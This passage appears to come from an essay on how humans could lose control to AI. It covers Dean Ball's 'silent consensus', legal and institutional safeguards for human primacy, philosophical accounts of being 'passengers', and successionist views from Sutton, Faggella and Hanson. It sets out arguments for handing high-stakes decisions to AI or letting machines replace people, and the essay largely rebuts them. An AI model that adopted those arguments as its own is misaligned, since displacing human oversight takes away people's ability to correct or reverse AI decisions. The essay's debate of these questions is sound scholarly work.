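Ball argues that the technology industry has plenty of positive visions of technology, such as flying cars and nuclear fusion, but none of how institutions will work. Instead he finds a rarely stated assumption, which he explains with a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods better than any human competitor, even one who uses AI. If people only slow the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". If this happens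 throughout the economy, competition will force people to give up control of commerce, and markets may come to serve the demands of machines at least as much as those of people.

Ball leaves open what would happen next. Machines that held people in high regard might share their wealth. A few people might gain extraordinary power over everyone else, or everyone might lose influence together. Human primacy ends in all these versions, and he calls this shared expectation the silent consensus.

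The company example resembles Critch's production web, but Ball is mainly arguing against the sense that nothing can be done. People in the industry agree on this future, he told the audience, because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. As evidence against inevitability, he said that if believers in the consensus had heard today's AI described five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment and disempowerment than there has been (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026).

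This is a fair point against people who expected rapid change, but it is weaker evidence about the eventual outcome. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation raises wages at first and lowers them only once machines can do most tasks, so a healthy labour market today fits both views. Ball accepts that he could be wrong, and said that "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window" if autonomous companies start to beat human ones.

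In August, Ball (2026) set out some principles in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, also as personal views. He wants human institutions to keep "primacy in the direction of world affairs", and he wants people to keep their autonomy in using AI even if that means somewhat less security and growth. In his view, when an AI system takes an action that could seriously harm bystanders or their property, it should be possible to trace the action to a responsible person or an organisation that people control. He also wants people to be able to use AI anonymously in many settings, and admits that his principles are in tension.

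He draws on James Madison, who helped write the American constitution and warned that "parchment barriers" do not stop people who have power. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he thinks people could keep voting and still lose their influence once the state no longer needed them. He therefore wants a balance of power in which no company, government or small group can dominate the rest.

*Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* is a hostile account of the lecture in The Harvard Salient, a student publication at Harvard. According to the article, Ball suggested that developers stop creating the most dangerous kinds of system, that only a trusted few have some information about AI, and perhaps that the government nationalise the industry. He preferred agreements and incentives to direct regulation, which could drive development underground. The article objects that this would give a few companies,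 presumably including OpenAI, a monopoly at public expense. If its account is accurate, the objection is serious, because restricting AI to a few people would keep humans in charge but still leave most people without a say.

Lawmakers could also reserve offices such as judge, minister and general for people. They could require that only people own companies, though by Millidge's argument about shareholders, the owners might still not know what to tell the managers. They could give people a right to have a human review decisions machines make about them, and let elected bodies reverse what machines have done.

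European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some important decisions that machines make alone. A company might try to avoid this by having an employee approve each result. In 2023 the EU's highest court made that harder by ruling that a credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The court considered who had really made the decision, even if someone else had signed it. A law of human primacy would need to apply the same test, because a person who cannot understand or stop a system may "remain legally responsible while exercising little substantive control", as The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* puts it.

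Suppose the city's charter says that only the elected council can pass a budget, that a human treasurer must sign it, and that a later council can reverse any part of it. A machine drafts a budget with 6,000 lines. If the council has 60 hours to review the draft, it can spend 36 seconds on each line, so its authority will be mostly nominal. It could do better by having the machine draft three budgets with different priorities. It could also pay 50 people to draft parts of the budget without the machine, so that someone would still know how. At $120,000 each, they would cost $6 million a year. The power to reverse decisions would need protection too, since a new council cannot reopen a bus depot if the machine has already sold the land. The charter could require a public vote before any sale of that kind.

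### What rivals would have to accept

In the city budget example, every way of keeping people in charge has a drawback. Under a ban, the city forgoes the $80 million. If the council uses only tools, or reads the budget before passing it, it has to wait. Setting the goal once takes the least time because the machines never have to stop and ask, but residents give up later choices. Even then, a machine that spends money on what residents value may grow more slowly than one built only to grow.

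These costs matter more if others avoid them. Suppose the city bans the machine while a neighbouring city uses it and cuts taxes by 4%. If 1% of the first city's taxpayers moved away each year, it would lose about 18% of them over 20 years. A national ban would remove this reason to move, but companies could still go to another country.

AI developers are in a similar position. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. In another 2026 post, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and called for an international body that could slow development if necessary (The Decoder, *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*). Amodei compares his proposed speed limit to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet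 Union limited their nuclear missiles, and thinks such a limit is only barely possible.

SALT was easier to verify than limits on AI training would be, because satellites could count missile silos. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need access to the building or to records from the chips. Aguirre argues in the conclusion of *Keep the Future Human* that limits would take less international cooperation than people might think. His claim has some support, because few companies make advanced chips and a few governments could therefore control most of the supply. But the United States and China would both have to agree, and both governments reacted to Amodei's first essay with suspicion.

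Cheaper measures need less agreement between rivals. The 50 people who maintain the city's budgeting skills would cost 0.3% of its spending, which it could probably afford even if its neighbour employed nobody. Countries could also train judges, engineers and officials to work without machines, and test every year whether they still can, without a treaty. But making machines wait for human approval at every important step could eliminate most of a country's growth, so countries would need their rivals to agree to do the same.

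## Whether being a passenger would be bad

Making machines wait for human approval could eliminate most of a country's growth, so it is worthwhile only if people would lose something important by becoming passengers. Suppose the machines are reliable and treat people well, and people live for centuries in good health, with plenty of money and time for their friends. It is not obvious what would be bad about being a passenger under those conditions.

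The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination means AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people can no longer build good lives for themselves, with food, friends and worthwhile things to do. Disenfranchisement means humans have no influence over the shape of civilisation. Comfortable passengers would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Whether they would also be dominated depends on what makes power illegitimate. A good basketball coach has a lot of power over the team, but this does not disempower the players, because they agree to it and benefit from it.

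Bales mostly leaves open whether disempowerment is bad, though he notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control is different from a democracy's. People who think human control is good in itself can accept this, because the good of ending the cruelty could outweigh the loss of control. They still have to explain what humans would be missing if they lived comfortably as passengers.

### Yudkowsky on the Culture

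In Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels, the citizens of the Culture live for about 400 years in perfect health and can have almost anything they ask for. Superintelligent machines called Minds run their ships and cities. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky treats the Culture as the benchmark for fictional utopias, but argues that something is wrong with it.

Yudkowsky complains that the citizens' elaborate games have no lasting consequences and that anyone who wants something asks a Mind how to get it. His main complaint is that the Minds exist at all. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who defeats the White Witch with four children at his side but could have done so without them, so that "the kids are just along for the ride". He asks readers whether they would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds around to "usurp the role of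 main character".

He does not object to great intelligence, and would like people to grow into Minds themselves at a pace that suits them. He wants the first superintelligence to be unconscious, partly so that creating it does not already decide that humanity has given way to a successor. But if an unconscious machine made all the important decisions, people would have as little to decide as they would under a conscious one. To avoid that, the machine would have to leave those decisions to people.

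Yudkowsky's question may also favour his answer, because he puts it to people who have never lived with Minds. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people would plug into a machine that gave them any experiences they wanted, and he expected most to refuse. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine that they were already in such a machine, and roughly half chose to stay. People seem to value both reality and the life they already know. Someone born in the Culture might therefore find a world without Minds frightening. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay also argues that the Culture's citizens need the Minds to protect them from ambitious people who would wreck everything.

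Yudkowsky also argues that the Minds do not need people, but "the humans need to be needed". One remedy would be to make people feel needed when they are not. *Varieties of Doom* (2025) describes an AI that gives people a new social circle in which everyone they meet is the AI in disguise, which they are expected to forget. Its users might feel like main characters all their lives. If that still seems like a loss, people want to matter and not just to feel that they do.

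### Danaher on agents and patients

The legal scholar John Danaher explains the loss differently in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2017). A moral agent can form goals, act on them and take responsibility for the results. A moral patient can benefit or suffer, and others owe it certain treatment, but it does not take charge of its own life. Healthy adults are both, whereas babies are mostly patients. Danaher worries that machines will make adults more like babies in this respect. He illustrates this with the film *WALL-E*, in which robots run a spaceship and carry the people on board around on motorised chairs, with an endless supply of food and entertainment. He calls these people "mere passengers in every sense of the word".

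His argument has two premises:

1. Anything that suppresses moral agency threatens some of the basic values of modern civilisation.
2. Current and future trends in AI and robotics will probably suppress it.

Danaher supports the first premise by pointing to the tradition, going back to ancient Greece, that a good life consists in developing courage, honesty and self-control. Courage is hard to develop if a machine removes every danger. He supports the second premise partly with the idea that agency is like a muscle, in that people must use it to keep it.

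Chan, in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity* (2020), replies that Danaher also needs to show both that AI will be friendly enough to leave people alive and that most people will give in to the temptation to rely on it too much. The muscle comparison gives some reason to doubt the second claim. Machines have taken over most heavy work, yet many people still exercise, and about 31% of the world's adults get less physical activity than the World Health Organization recommends. If moral agency followed the same pattern, many people would lose some of it but most would keep enough.

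Passengers could also remain moral agents in their private lives, where they could keep promises, look after a sick friend or admit to having been wrong. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) claims that losing autonomy would turn humans into something closer to slaves, but it defines autonomy as the ability to direct one's own life, including what to believe and whom to love. Passengers could keep that ability unless they let machines make those choices too.

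### Pettit's kind master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that a person can be unfree even if nobody ever interferes with her. He develops an idea from ancient Rome, where the opposite of a free person was a slave. Slaves lacked freedom "no matter how much latitude their master chose to give them" (Pettit 2026, *Domination and Subordination*). A slave with a kind master might do as she liked every day of her life, but only because he allowed it. A free person has legal protection that does not depend on anyone's wishes.

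The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky reportedly said of computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's idea to this prospect. Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would be a master, because it could interfere in people's lives whenever it chose, and that no one is free under a master. If people should want to be free, then they should not want such a superintelligence. On this view, people would still not be free under a better-aligned superintelligence, even though it would treat them more kindly.

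Dependence on goodwill is also risky. If a kind master has a 0.1% chance of turning unkind each year, someone who lives under him for 400 years has about a one in three chance of seeing it happen. But the supposition that passengers live long and well rules out this risk, and Pettit's slave would be unfree even if her master's kindness were certain to last. It is less clear whether people would be unfree under a machine built so that it *cannot* mistreat them. Such a machine would be more like a law than a master, provided nobody could rebuild it.

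Pettit's standard may be too demanding. A large enough group of neighbours could overpower almost anyone, so if the mere ability to interfere takes away freedom, almost nobody has ever been free. Pettit's defenders can answer that neighbours would have to organise, and that police and other citizens would stop them, whereas nothing would stop a superintelligence. But many religious people believe that an all-powerful God could interfere in their lives at any moment, and few of them think this makes their lives worse.

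The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose challenge Pettit discusses, thinks people's real objection is to having a lower standing than someone else. A flood can ruin a farmer without making her its inferior. If Kolodny is right, whether passengers would have a complaint could depend on whether the machines were capable of looking down on people.

Passengers might not mind any of this, but that would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong. Breeders have produced dogs that enjoy living with people, so a dog's happiness doesn't show that its ancestors would have chosen the arrangement. Cara Addleman, in an abstract for the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Annual Conference 2026* (2026), discusses people who come to want what an unjust society offers them. She argues that some groups dominate others by having too much influence over what those others want. She compares the dominating groups to a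 benevolent monarch who stops her subjects from dominating one another but still has unilateral power over them all. Machines that educated children and chose their entertainment would have far more influence over what people want than any monarch.

### One person's influence and humanity's

Most people have never had much effect on history, so they might seem to lose very little by becoming passengers. Suppose 10 million people vote in a referendum and each is equally likely to vote either way. The chance that one more vote breaks a tie is about one in 4,000. If each is instead 51% likely to vote one way, the chance is practically zero. Losing the right to vote would therefore barely change what any one citizen could bring about.

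If machines decided the referendum instead, the citizens together would lose all their influence over the result, even though each of them had almost none to lose. Adding up the individual losses therefore understates the collective loss. Philosophers study a similar puzzle in climate change, where many acts together cause harm although no single act seems to make a significant difference, as Andrea Asker notes in another of the Society for Applied Philosophy abstracts.

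Having a little influence also matters more than it seems when people share goals. In 1800, someone who wanted to abolish slavery could do little alone, but she could join a movement that eventually succeeded. A passenger who wanted such a change would have no movement to join that could bring it about.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that there is "a fairly strong sense in which humanity has never controlled its own future", even collectively. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that states, slavery and epidemic disease would follow. He thinks no generation really chooses what comes next as long as societies compete strongly or drift at random.

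He suggests replacing the fear of "losing control" with more specific worries. People might have unusually little influence over their own lives and surroundings, they might be unusually dissatisfied with the world, or humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and take control for the first time. Comfortable passengers would be satisfied and could still run their private lives, so the last worry fits them best. A commenter adds that humanity could lose the potential to control its future even if it has never used that potential. Similarly, a citizen who never votes still loses something if the government takes away her right to vote.

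Garfinkel is right about the past ten thousand years, but people have steered some important things over decades. Governments agreed to eradicate smallpox and had done it by 1980, and in 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. People have been much better at correcting particular harms than at choosing what kind of civilisation to have. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly locates the danger in permanently losing the means to revise arrangements, not in AI doing tasks that people used to do. Passengers would therefore mainly lose the ability to notice a mistake and do something about it together.

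### Pleasure, play and chosen purposes

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would live for in a "solved world" where machines could do everything better. He thinks that many leisure activities, like work, would lose their point. Someone who goes to the gym to stay fit could take a pill instead, and a robot might be better than a parent at comforting a child.

Bostrom thinks several kinds of value would remain. Pleasure would still be good, and people could have much more of it. They could appreciate beauty, understand difficult ideas and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals, such as climbing a mountain without help. Other people and tradition would also give them some purposes that machines could not fulfil for them. For example, a family may want a dead woman's brother to sing at her funeral, even though a machine might sing better.

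Games are the clearest example of a purpose people can keep when machines outperform them. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but then she would not be playing golf. Chess is still very popular decades after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Although Danaher had worried about people becoming passive, he later defended a life built largely around games and other low-stakes pursuits in his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019). The Machine Ethics Podcast episode *Automation and Utopia with John Danaher* covers his argument that people should hate their jobs.

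Yudkowsky's complaint about the Culture's games still applies, because a doctor fighting an epidemic wants it to end, not just to be good at fighting it. If a machine could end it the same day, her work would become a hobby, and it would be rather selfish to insist on doing it herself. But it would be strange to regret this loss of purpose, since it happens only because the patients recover. Yudkowsky himself says that saving people from suffering cannot give life a lasting meaning, because eventually nobody needs saving.

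Bostrom makes a good case that a passenger's life could be well worth living. But nearly everything on his list is something individuals or small groups enjoy, so it does little to replace deciding together what kind of society to live in. People could elect a council to run a pretend city, but they would know it wasn't real.

### Whether it matters who decides

Suppose machines would govern so much better than people that they could prevent half of all deaths among children under five. Nearly 5 million children under five die each year, so keeping people in charge would mean more than 2 million preventable deaths a year. Anyone who says that human control is worth that many deaths needs a very good argument.

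Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, accepts this kind of reasoning. He wants people to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that are aligned, coherent and well tested, and that change their priorities in response to moral arguments. He thinks this would lead to a much better future than keeping human control or locking in today's values. Grilo (2023), in *Are we confident that superintelligent artificial intelligence disempowering humans would be bad?*, asks whether more intelligent beings might make better moral choices, at least if there are moral facts to discover. A commenter on *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* says only that it would be "OK" if humans received less than 1% of the world's income but lived well and the machines treated them well.

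These arguments are strong if the choice is between good government by machines and bad government by people. But people could also ask machines how to save the children and then do it themselves, which would give them most of the benefit and leave them in charge. They would lose only the benefit of not having to decide, which might be small for vaccines and large for problems that need a thousand decisions an hour. Nobody knows how often slow human decisions would lead to deaths.

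People would also have to recognise good moral judgment before they handed control to it. If a machine concluded that something most people find abhorrent was right, people would struggle to tell whether it had made a moral discovery or had a fault. A trial period would help, as long as people could still take back control at the end.

Human control over AI may also be morally bad in some ways. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* discusses the philosopher Sven Nyholm's challenge to the idea that such control is always good. In a paper listed on PhilPeople, Bales argues that if AI systems had moral status, designing them to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. People who refused to be passengers because they found dependence degrading would then have to explain why it was acceptable to keep conscious machines in the same position.

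### Mind children and worthy successors

Some writers go further than saying that machines could matter morally as much as people do, and would let machines inherit the future. This view is called successionism. The roboticist Hans Moravec set out an early version in *Mind Children* (1988), where he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and expected them to outgrow people as children outgrow their parents.

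Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, has argued since 2023 that people should prepare for succession by machines and not resist it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025, he gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable: humanity has no single authority that could decide otherwise, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. He added that people can choose whether to see these machines as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by.

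All four of Sutton's reasons are about what will happen, so even if they are correct, succession could still be a disaster. The objections that LeCun and others make to equating intelligence with power also apply to the last reason.

Dan Faggella, who founded an AI research firm, hopes for a "worthy successor". According to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he defines it as a being cleverer, more capable and better at surviving than humanity as a whole, and therefore of greater moral value. He expects people to "fade out" soon after machines reach human-level general intelligence, and doubts that they will have much control over this. In TechTarget's podcast he says they could at least try to arrange "a nice way of bowing out".

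The case for a worthy successor begins with the premise that moral worth does not depend on biology, which many opponents of the case also accept. If a machine could suffer, it would be wrong to torture it for fun, whatever it was made of. The next premise is that successors could be better than people. *The Fourth World* suggests that very different minds might have access to kinds of moral value that humans cannot experience or even imagine, much as humans have experiences that present AI systems probably lack. A commenter on *Alignment and Succession the Ideology of Successionism* therefore thinks it is too early to rule out every form of succession, but also warns against rushing into anything irreversible.

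But these premises do not establish that machines should replace people. A stranger who matters as much as a homeowner, and may even be kinder and more talented, is still not entitled to her house. Successors could also be added to the world without displacing anyone. *A Case Against Successionism for Galaxy-brain Gavin* argues that even readers with no loyalty to their species should prefer humanity, starting from the long process of evolution that formed it.

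### Hanson on descendants

Robin Hanson thinks people who fear the values of future machines should be just as worried about the values of future humans. In a 2012 comment on Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter *Intelligence Explosion*, he argues that values have always changed from one generation to the next, and have changed faster as economies and technology have grown faster. Older people therefore share the world with younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike. Parents have long tried to pass on their values, with "modest success". Hanson calls trying to control the values of all future minds "value totalitarianism". He doubts it is feasible and thinks it would require a dangerous concentration of power.

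*AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) predicts that within about a century, technology and the economy will be changing more than 50 times as fast as they do today. If culture kept pace, someone who lived for 80 years would see as much change as 4,000 years would bring at today's rate. It concludes that, even without AI, the future "was never going to be aligned".

Hanson's argument is mainly about values, not about who is in control. Earlier generations lost influence to their descendants, but control stayed with humans, and each generation had its turn. A woman who disliked what her grandchildren did with the country had already helped to run it, and her grandchildren could later change their minds. Under machine rule, no later generation of humans would have a turn.

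In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that AIs are "literally our descendants", so control would remain in our lineage. He defines a person's "genes" as whatever shapes the behaviour of that person and their descendants, and says that most of this has been culture rather than DNA for at least the last ten thousand years. Developers are now giving machines human tendencies such as humour, friendship and respect for law, so in his view the machines will pass these on. He compares opposition to AI with keeping people on Earth for fear that their descendants in space would one day outnumber those who stayed.

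Space settlers, however, would be human and would inherit human emotions, whereas developers cannot yet reliably give machines the values they intend. Calling a machine a child does not show that it resembles a descendant in the ways that matter, since people could also call a computer virus or a nuclear weapon their child, as noted in the post that reproduces Hanson's 2012 comment. Hanson also appeals to natural selection, which favours instincts to support one's descendants. But people are free to want things that natural selection does not favour, as those who use contraception already do.

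Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a debate in which the AI researcher Katja Grace replies more simply that it would be bad if most of the future went to values that produced nothing she considers good. Hanson may be right that human descendants could also cause this, but that would give people who care about the future a second worry without removing the first.

### Experience, consent and the meaning of "better"

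A successor might have no experiences at all. The astronomer Martin Rees supports succession only if the successor is conscious, as the title of The Trajectory's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside* indicates. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines. Suppose a successor had a 10% chance of being conscious and, if conscious, would have a future containing 100 times as much good as humanity's. The expected value of the successor's future would be ten times that of humanity's, but there would be a 90% chance of replacing people with something that felt nothing.

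Successionists do not have to take that gamble soon. Each year of delay puts about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe out of range, so waiting 1,000 years to study consciousness would lose about one part in 5 million. Even a slightly better chance of getting the answer right would justify that loss, provided humanity survived the wait. Competition might prevent anyone from waiting, as Sutton's premises imply, but that failure to coordinate would not be an argument for succession.

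Faggella's definition of "worthy" does not establish what makes a successor better. Bacteria have survived far longer than people, but few people would call them more valuable for that reason. One machine might be happier than people, another wiser, and a third more likely to last a billion years. Each could arguably be the best successor, and there is no agreed way to choose between them. Under his definition, moral value also follows from capability, and this is the claim that most needs an argument.

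The people alive today have not agreed to become passengers. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* reports that when the former congressman Brad Carson told Faggella's invitation-only symposium on worthy successors that he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella called him brave for coming. Waiting for everyone's consent would prevent almost any change, and nobody agreed to the Industrial Revolution either. But people who disliked what factories did to them could organise and win shorter hours and safer machines. Passengers who disliked their situation would have no such remedy, nor would their children, who could not have been asked.
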